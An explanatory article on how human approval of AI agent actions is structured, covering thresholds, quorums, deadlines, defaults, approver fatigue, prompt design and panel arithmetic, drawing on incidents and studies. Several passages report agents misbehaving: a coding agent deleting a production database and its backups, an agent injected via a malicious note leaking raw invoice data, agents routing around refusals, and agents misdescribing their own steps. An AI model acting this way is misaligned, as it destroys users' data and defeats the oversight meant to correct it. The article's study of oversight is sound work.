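# Approval thresholds, quorums, deadlines and defaults for human sign-off on AI actions

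## What a sign-off rule consists of

A sign-off rule determines whether an AI system may carry out an action that needs human approval. It sets who may approve, how many of them must agree, how many must take part, how long they have, and what happens if too few answer. Such rules matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use other software to do tasks such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. A request is an action, or a bundle of actions, sent to people for approval. The requester is the agent, or the person or team running it, and an approver is anyone entitled to approve or refuse the request.

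On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to notice a mistake and step in. A sign-off rule would have held the call until people had answered.

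Suppose an agent asks nine approvers for permission to delete a customer database. Four approve, two refuse, one reads the request and abstains, and two never answer. The sign-off rule determines whether the agent may delete the database.

| Rule | Count | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| At least three approvals | 4 approvals | Goes ahead |
| More approvals than refusals | 4 against 2 | Goes ahead |
| Approval by more than half of all nine | 4 of 9 | Blocked |
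| More approvals than refusals, and at least seven votes either way | 6 votes | Blocked |
| More approvals than refusals, and at least five approvals | 4 approvals | Blocked |
| More approvals than refusals, unless two people refuse | 2 refusals | Blocked |
| Approval by more than half of all nine, with silence counting as approval | 4 + 2 = 6 of 9 | Goes ahead |

### The parts of the rule

The approver pool is the group of people entitled to answer, in this case nine. The approval threshold is the number or share of approvals the action needs. Many rules also add a quorum, a word with three meanings that are easy to confuse.

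A participation quorum is the minimum number of people who must vote, either way, for the result to count. An approval quorum is a minimum number of votes in favour, on top of a majority of the votes cast. *Referendums in Europe*, a study of the legal rules in European states, makes the same distinction for citizens' votes. Some countries require a certain percentage of registered voters to turn out, while others require a certain percentage of the electorate to approve. A rejection quorum is a number of votes against that blocks the proposal even if more people vote for it, so a rejection quorum of one gives every approver a veto.

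An approval quorum, which requires a majority that includes a minimum number of approvals, is sometimes equivalent to a plain threshold. Among nine people, five approvals always outnumber the refusals, so a quorum of five and a threshold of five give the same result. With a minimum of four, the results can differ. If four people approve and five refuse, a threshold of four allows the deletion, but an approval quorum of four does not, because there is no majority in favor.

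The window is the time during which people can approve or refuse. The default outcome is what happens if the window closes before the request has reached its threshold or quorum. The request may lapse, wait, or pass to someone more senior. The action may also go ahead under tacit approval, which treats silence until the deadline as consent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, keeps the default separate from the vote. Approval lets the agent continue and rejection ends the action. Each organisation chooses whether a timeout ends the action or leaves it on hold, but cannot choose tacit approval.

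Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its customers a working rule with most of these parts. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a fixed list of protected operations. When a requester attempts one of them, the operation waits until M of the N members of an approval team approve it. The team has 24 hours to respond. Expired requests and missing answers count as rejections, and an operation that gets its M approvals runs automatically. A team must have between three and twenty approvers and a threshold of at least two. Changing a team's threshold or membership requires the team's own approval, so an administrator cannot lower the threshold alone.

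An M-of-N rule needs no participation quorum, since M approvals already require M people to take part. It also creates an implicit blocking minority, because once N − M + 1 people refuse, too few remain to reach the threshold. With nine approvers, blocking takes six refusals if the threshold is four and three if it is seven.

Other designs write the blocking number down. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a panel of evaluators votes on each change that an agent proposes, and riskier changes call for a higher threshold, a more varied panel or human review. Let k be the approval threshold and r the rejection quorum. The decision then works as follows:

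- reject, if anyone with a veto refuses or if at least r evaluators refuse;
- approve, if no veto holder refuses, fewer than r evaluators refuse and at least k approve;
- escalate, in every other case.

If nobody holds a veto, the nine answers on the customer database allow the deletion when k = 4 and r = 3, and escalate it when k = 5 and r = 3. When r = 2 the request fails, whatever k is. A formula like this also needs a time window for answers, because otherwise it would escalate every request immediately, before anyone had answered.

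### Abstentions, absences and percentages

A refusal, an abstention and an absence mean different things. Someone who refuses has judged the action and opposes it. Someone who abstains has seen the request but declines to take a side, perhaps because the matter is outside their competence. Someone who is absent may be on holiday or may never have received the notification.

Whether these differences affect the result depends on the rule. Under a fixed threshold, only approvals count, so the five people in the example who did not approve all had the same effect. Under a majority of votes cast, a refusal counts against the request, while abstentions and absences are ignored. A participation quorum can even make a refusal help the requester, so opponents have a reason to stay away. In the example, the deletion failed because only six of the required seven votes were cast. If one of the absent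 approvers had voted to refuse, the quorum would have been met and the deletion would have passed by four votes to three.

A percentage threshold also needs a base. In *Measuring social consensus*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Flater (2024) distinguishes four: all seats on the voting body, filled seats, members present, and members who did not abstain. If the panel in the example had a tenth seat that was vacant, the same four approvals would be a different percentage of each base.

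| Base | Approvals | Share | More than half? | At least two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seats | 4 of 10 | 40% | No | No |
| Filled seats | 4 of 9 | 44% | No | No |
| Members present | 4 of 7 | 57% | Yes | No |
| Members voting for or against | 4 of 6 | 67% | Yes | Yes |

Flater points out that abstaining has the same effect as voting no on every base except the last. A policy that requires "majority approval" without naming the base therefore doesn't settle whether this database gets deleted. "Present" is also hard to apply to approvals, since there is usually no meeting. Before the software can count, someone has to decide whether an approver who opened the message and closed it again was present.

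Flater also distinguishes two ways of failing to reach a decision. If enough people vote but neither side reaches the threshold, the result is negative, which is evidence that the group does not agree. If too few people vote, the result is null and gives no evidence of the group's view. Neither result authorises the deletion, and many systems would log the two identically. But it makes sense to find more approvers after a null result and to change the request after a negative one.

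### Two kinds of error

A sign-off rule can err by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that an approver or a panel refuses. A false refusal is a harmless request that people refuse or let lapse.

If the same people give the same answers, making a rule stricter or looser cannot reduce both false approvals and false refusals. Raising the approval threshold, participation quorum or approval quorum lets fewer requests through, both harmful and harmless. Raising the rejection quorum lets more of both through, because it takes more refusals to block a request. The effect of a short window depends on the default. If silence means refusal, a short window causes more false refusals because busy people miss harmless requests. If silence means approval, it lets more harmful actions through because people who would have objected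 have no time to look.

Choosing which actions need approval involves the same trade-off. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" with three stages. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, passes those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Sorting that is too cautious holds up safe work, while sorting that is too lax lets dangerous actions through without human review. Sending everything to a person doesn't solve the problem, because people who see too many prompts start to approve by reflex and miss harmful requests.

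The two errors seldom do equal harm. Refusing to delete an obsolete database wastes some storage and leads to a second request. PocketOS lost data and 30 hours of service when a database it was using was deleted. This difference is a reason for strict rules on deletions, but it does not hold for every action an agent might request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* would require human sign-off to restart a safety-critical industrial process, where a wrong refusal or a slow answer could itself do serious harm.

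### Approval first, or veto in time

Questions about defaults and time windows are older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Their ten-level scale, from full human control to full computer autonomy, became a standard reference in automation research. In the version that the aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces, the computer at level 5 carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a restricted time.

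Silence counts as refusal at level 5 of the scale and as approval at level 6. At level 5, nothing happens until someone says yes, so a request could stay open indefinitely without danger. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless someone objects within a set window, and the length of that window is the human's main protection. If all nine approvers in the example had been asleep, the database would have been lost at level 6 but not at level 5.

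*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it puts everything on one line, as though more automation had to mean less human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. Sign-off can combine the two. For example, an agent can plan and carry out an entire data migration by itself and still need five approvals for the deletion at the end. The scale also includes only one human, so it doesn't cover thresholds or quorums.

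*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is a recent successor that names each of its five levels after the user's role. At level 4 the user is an "approver", and the agent works alone, consulting the user only before consequential actions, when it fails, or when it reaches a high-risk state. Only the "observer" at level 5 has less to do, with activity logs to read and an emergency off switch. On this view, approval gives the user very little control. The framework leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless, and how an agent should recognise a consequential action that the user did not specify beforehand.

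### How common approval is

Runtime approval, in which the agent pauses until a person allows or rejects an action, is already common in deployed agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 (71%) of the 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026. Sixteen systems let people set boundaries in advance, such as the folders or networks an agent may access, and 14 let them write policies.

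The researchers surveyed widely used coding, computer-use and enterprise products, working from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. The 71% therefore applies to well-known products, not to agents in general. It also measures how many products have the feature, not whether people leave it on. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two of the coding tools in the survey, each have a mode that skips every approval.

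Most of these systems ask one user to approve one command. The simplest prompts offer "allow" and "deny". The most common type also lets the user save the answer, for the session or permanently, so that one click authorises every later action of the same kind. A few products ask for approval of larger pieces of work. Devin, a software engineering agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code.

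Wang and colleagues classify approval mechanisms by six features: what the user approves, at what level of detail, what triggers the prompt, which answers are available, how the system limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. The six do not include the number of approvers, the deadline or the default, so there is no count of how many products can require a second person. Only 5 of the 59 academic papers in their survey propose a runtime approval mechanism, so much of the evidence on group decisions has to come from elsewhere, mainly from votes by citizens.

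Referendums are a useful comparison because they decide yes-or-no questions under the same thresholds and quorums, and because opponents can either vote no or stay away, like approvers who doubt a request. The comparison is weak where size, repetition and duty matter. One absence among nine approvers lowers turnout by 11 percentage points. A panel may decide dozens of requests a week, whereas Flater notes that public votes are infrequent and costly. An employer can also make answering part of an approver's job.

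## How well one person's approval works, and what to ask people to approve

Every sign-off rule counts individual answers, so its value depends on how often each approver catches a bad action. In experiments from 2026, that rate ranged from about 5% to about 76%. The people who caught about 5% had already clicked through dozens of prompts, while those who caught about 76% answered twelve requests in all, each of which told them what the action would lead to. It therefore makes sense to decide what to show approvers, and how often, before deciding how many approvers to require.

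### A trial with 1,053 testers

The low figure comes from a trial of Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

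Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic put the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode let through. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

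Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful approver would also allow nearly all of them. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence: users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably clumsy or missed the point rather than unsafe, but the rejections do show that people read plans before answering.

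Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

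These results need some discounting. Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default for most of its paying subscribers. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people may read more carefully when they are guarding a database they depend on. Users in the field comparison chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A catch rate means little without that figure, because someone could catch every harmful command by refusing all commands.

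The company's own advice is more cautious than its headline. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, and acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) is broadly persuaded and accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he asks for independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

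The 13.6% is best taken as the catch rate of a person clicking through plain prompts with little at stake, and it is a poor estimate of how much an attentive approver can catch.

### Why attention falls

Hospitals had this problem before software companies did. Doctors dismiss most of the drug interaction warnings they get from prescribing software. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts, depending on the health system. At one large medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, cut the number of alerts by 75%, and found that clinicians accepted the new version better.

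In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, people have too much to process and cannot tell informative alerts from the rest. In desensitisation, they stop responding to an alert because they have seen the same one so often. Designers need different remedies for each. Sending fewer or clearer requests relieves overload, while the remedy for desensitisation is to remove the repeated request, for example by settling it once with a rule. Both mechanisms may operate together. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

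Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly review code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rise in approvals shrinks to about six percentage points when each reviewer counts equally, regardless of how many reviews they did. Some of the rise may be justified, since reviewers learn what an agent does well and agents improve. Anthropic's trial does not have that ambiguity, because the planted command was dangerous regardless of how well the agent had performed before.

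Asking for approval too often can leave an organisation with no sign-off at all, because many users end up switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command in effect allows everything, because Python can do whatever a shell can.

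### What people read, and what helps them find errors

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

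Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People tend to overstate their own diligence, but even if these answers are accurate, a harmful action that looks routine triggers none of this extra care.

Many prompts make harmful actions look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let everything run without prompts. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

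In an experiment from November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured how much a better prompt helps (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). In their starting case, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows how the agent built the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

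The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful, and assigned each volunteer to one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact file, recipient and other details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
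| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the gain came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to add a little and to save time, but the adjusted difference from the full log, 7.9 percentage points, is compatible with no effect. Decisions on harmless requests got slightly worse at each step. Where the violation depended on a chain through several files, stating the consequence did not help, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

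Even with the plainest display, the volunteers in this experiment had a catch rate of 45%, more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. Of the many differences between the two tasks, two are likely to matter. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session. The volunteers also only had to judge requests, while the testers were trying to get coding work done. Real approvers are closer to the testers on both counts, so their catch rates in daily use would probably be lower than the percentages in the table. The ranking of the displays is more likely to stay the same.

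More explanation can also make people wrongly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with twelve participants each, on how people check the finished work of a web-browsing agent. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 73% to 77%. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

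Participants often justified these mistakes by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier round, the researchers compared a flowchart of the agent's steps with a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist, though the tasks differed between the two displays. This suggests that a sign-off prompt should state what will be true after the action ("customer records from before 2024 will no longer exist, and there is no backup") rather than describe how the agent arrived at it.

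### Approving an action or a plan

A designer can ask people to approve each action, to approve a plan that covers many actions, or to set a standing rule in advance. Approving each action gives the most exact control, because the approver sees the command that will run, but it also produces the most prompts.

Asking people to approve a plan replaces many of those prompts with one decision, made before the agent acts. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running agents on particle accelerators and other safety-critical equipment, can have the agent write a full plan before it uses any tool. Operators can then approve, edit or reject individual steps. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people consider requests of this size before answering.

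But an agent can still make mistakes after a person approves a good plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, 717 tasks had a plan of the highest quality, and the agent still got 235 of them (33%) wrong. In nearly half of the failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. For example, an agent following a plan to delete the test database might enter the name of the live one. Agents' descriptions of individual steps can be unreliable too. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was that the agent did something different from what it said it was doing.

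Approving a plan works for setting the direction of a job, but steps that nobody can undo need their own approval when they come up. The prompt for that approval should take its details from the command itself, since the agent's summary may be wrong. If the command changes after someone has approved it, the approval should lapse.

Refusals need a defined scope as well. An agent that is denied one action will often try another route to the same goal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by other means and could not tell whether it was still respecting the interviewee's limits. A single "deny" button does not let the user specify whether they mean "do not read this password file" or "do not attempt anything that needs the password."

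### Standing rules, and the trouble with "ask"

Standing rules could save people the most work, since one decision can settle hundreds of later requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether they also protect people. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven overreached, and included reading the user's bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

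One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let eight required actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

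| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time. Participants using them needed 129 seconds on average, including the time spent setting them, compared with 142 seconds for case-by-case approval.

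The rules protected people poorly because most of them only referred the decision back to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in total. "Allow" rules let 15 run, "never" rules stopped 31, and "ask" rules referred the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The "allow" and "never" rules together blocked 67% of the overreaching actions they covered, while participants blocked 33% of those they were asked about.

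That last comparison may make firm rules look more effective than they are, since cautious people are more likely to choose "never". This difference in who chose "never" could also help explain why the people who did get prompts approved so many. It cannot explain the overall 20-point gap, which covers all 245 actions, including those that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have just written a set of rules feel protected and relax, but Yan's data cannot confirm this. Many participants did go against their own earlier judgement. Of the 56 prompts for actions they had said before the task should never be taken, they approved 24.

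The experiment has limits. It simulated a day, with no real money or data. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap is even wider, at 25 points, in the original random sample. The four categories may have been too broad for anyone to commit to. "Never delete anything" would stop useful work, so "ask" was often a sensible choice. But broad categories don't explain every "ask" choice, because 23 of the 35 participants chose it for private information, where every action was overreach.

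A standing rule is worth having when the same answer is right for every case it covers. Such rules are usually narrow, covering, for example, payments to one supplier below a set amount or deletions in one temporary folder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, suggests that a system could learn these rules, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. Their warning is the stronger argument, given how many approvals are reflexes. A system that learned from the testers in Anthropic's trial would learn to approve dangerous commands. Yan's suggestion avoids this problem by having the system detect a pattern, propose a narrow rule, and wait for the user to confirm it.

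### Which actions to send to people

Huang and Zhou's approval gate considers whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. These two criteria also offer a workable way to decide whether people should approve individual actions, plans or rules. Actions that are easy to undo and can do little harm run without approval and are logged. Actions that are easy to undo but could cause wide disruption go into a plan for someone to approve. Narrow standing rules suit small actions that can't be undone, such as a routine email to a known customer. Large actions that can't be undone each need individual approval.

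For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes notifying the user and allowing a short period, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. This treats silence as approval, so it protects only users who are watching the screen.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as much as on the type of action. Deleting a file is far less serious if a backup exists. PocketOS lost its backups together with its database, so it would have been wrong to class that deletion as recoverable because the database had backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt show whether someone can roll the action back, and how. Sending information outside the organisation counts as irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

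Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic used a model to judge a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, looking at each action on its own, and only 0.8% were judged irreversible. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo, so the share is probably higher at a bank or a hospital.

Sorting actions by kind introduces errors. Yan built a classifier that sorts software tools by the kind of action they perform, based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never allow" rule for each kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Huang and Zhou note that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are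 a burden to maintain.

People also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 actions while playing each of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Three simulated reviewers are weak evidence about human disagreement, but a gap this large is a reason to write down criteria for sorting actions by risk that the whole organisation can use.

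The hardest cases for any such scheme are those like the auditor's file, where individually harmless steps add up to a harmful sequence. Sorting actions one at a time will miss these cases. The software has to record where each file came from, so that a file with raw invoice rows in its history counts as sensitive even when neither its name nor its recipient is sensitive.

### A daily budget, with 400 requests

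If attention runs out, each approver needs a limit on requests per day. Turan simulates an approver who catches everything up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until only 20% remains. With a capacity of 25 requests, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent the approver 64% of all actions. It then let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when it sent everything. The pattern follows from the assumption that people tire, and both percentages are high because Turan chose difficult cases and the software that sorted them was weak. The simulation does show that sending more requests to the same person can let more harm through.

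*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. When requests exceed it, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The maximum should be the lower of the number of requests an approver has time to decide properly and the number they can answer before their attention slips. At 33 seconds per decision, half an hour a day is enough for about 54 requests. No study has established the second number, but the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was down to 5% after 50 prompts, so it should be well below 50. Twenty requests a day is a cautious starting point, which a team can adjust by planting test requests and seeing how many its approvers catch.

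Suppose software blocks every request on a company's forbidden list, and the company's agents make 400 other requests a day, four of them harmful. The company lets 300 run with a log entry because they are easy to undo, settles 60 with narrow standing rules, and sends 40 to people. One harmful request is mistakenly sorted into the first group, and the other three reach the approvers. If each approver reviews at most 20 requests a day, the company needs two approvers, or four if every request needs two approvals.

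The next table compares this with showing people every request and requiring one approval for each. The catch rates for plain prompts are Anthropic's, 17% for a person's first 50 requests and 5% after that, so someone who answers all 400 averages (50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) / 400 = 6.5%. The rate for prompts that state the consequence is the 75.8% that Hossain and colleagues measured. The decision times and the refusals of harmless requests also come from their figures.

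| Arrangement | Requests each | Total time | Harmful requests caught, of 4 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 to one person, plain prompts | 400 | 109 min | 0.3 | 33 |
| All 400 to eight people, plain prompts | 50 | 109 min | 0.7 | 33 |
| 40 to two people, plain prompts | 20 | 11 min | 0.5 | 3 |
| 40 to two people, consequence stated | 20 | 22 min | 2.3 | 5 |
| All 400 to twenty people, consequence stated | 20 | 221 min | 3.0 | 56 |

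These are averages over many days, and the 2.3 and 3.0 are optimistic, because harmful requests were so common in the experiment behind them.

One objection is that fewer prompts leave more actions unseen. Here nobody looks at 360 of the 400 before they run, and one of those is harmful. The table partly supports this objection. If people paid the same attention to every request, showing them more requests would always catch more harmful ones. Eight people with plain prompts catch 0.7 harmful requests by looking at everything, compared with 0.5 for two people looking at a selection. An organisation that can spare twenty approvers and tolerate 56 wrongly refused requests a day would do best to show them everything with good prompts.

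Most organisations have a fixed number of approvers, and then the comparison changes. Let s be the share of harmful requests that the sorting sends to people. Showing a selection catches more than showing everything when

s × (catch rate on the selection) > (catch rate on everything).

For one person with plain prompts, this means s × 17% > 6.5%, so selection is better if the sorting finds at least 38% of the harmful requests. Turan's fatigue curve, with a capacity of 25, gives a similar threshold of 31%, because the approver would catch about 94% of the harmful requests in a batch of 40 and 29% in a batch of 400. Only a bad sorting scheme would fall below these thresholds, but a company that has never checked its sorting can't be sure it meets them.

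People can still watch the actions they aren't asked to approve. In Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues from this that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument holds for work that someone can stop or reverse, but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds. A request therefore belongs among the 40 when the sorting leaves it unclear whether anyone could undo the action.

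## Choosing how many approvals to require

If one approver misses most harmful requests, requiring several approvals can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many approvers must agree and whether they tend to miss the same things.

### The arithmetic for independent approvers

In the simplest case, a panel has n approvers, all of them answer, nobody influences anybody else, and the action goes ahead if at least k approve. If each person approves a given request with probability a, the probability that it passes is

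P(pass) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. A designer has to work this out twice. For harmful requests, a is one minus the catch rate, and for harmless requests it is one minus the false refusal rate. If everyone must approve, k equals n and the sum shrinks to a^n.

The testers in Anthropic's trial had a catch rate of 13.6%. There is no published figure for their false refusals, so the table uses an assumed rate of 3%, the share of single permission requests that Claude Code's users reject.

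| Approvers | All must approve: harmful refused | All must approve: harmless refused | Majority: harmful refused | Majority: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 14.1% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 73.2% | 24.0% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

When everyone must approve, one refusal blocks the action, so each extra approver raises both the catch rate and the number of false refusals. Nine people who each catch 13.6% of harmful requests would together catch 73%, but they would also refuse almost a quarter of harmless ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a single volunteer who saw the action's consequence spelled out caught 75.8% of harmful requests and refused 14.2% of harmless ones. The experiment's conditions favored the volunteers, but adding approvers is still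 an inefficient substitute for a good prompt. Nine approvals for each of 40 daily requests would take eighteen people if each person reviewed twenty requests a day.

Under a majority rule the same people get worse as the panel grows. With three approvers, blocking a harmful request takes two refusals, and two people who each refuse 13.6% of the time rarely do so together. (With two approvers, "more than half" means both, so the rules are identical.)

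This also means that adding people to a panel can make it less safe. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves that if the threshold stays the same, a larger committee is more likely to accept any project, good or bad. In the example, requiring two approvals catches 25.4% of harmful requests on a panel of two, 5.0% on a panel of three, and 0.15% on a panel of five. A manager who adds three colleagues to a two-person panel for extra safety but leaves the threshold at two therefore removes nearly all of its protection. Amazon's multi-party approval allows this setup.

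### Why a majority can make poor approvers worse

The pattern follows from the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, everyone picks one, all voters are equally competent, they judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Then the probability that a majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises with every pair of voters added, and approaches certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows.

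The theorem applies separately to an approver's accuracy on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The testers were right about 13.6% of harmful commands and, by assumption, 97% of harmless ones. Majority voting moves the first figure towards 0% and the second towards 100%, so the panel approves practically everything.

Requiring a majority to approve becomes attractive when each approver catches more than half of harmful requests. If three approvers each matched the volunteers' rates, catching 75.8% of harmful requests and refusing 14.2% of harmless ones, a majority vote would catch 85.3% and refuse 5.5%. A majority vote of nine would catch 95.7% and refuse 0.4%. Requiring all nine to approve would catch almost every harmful request, but it would also refuse three quarters of the harmless ones.

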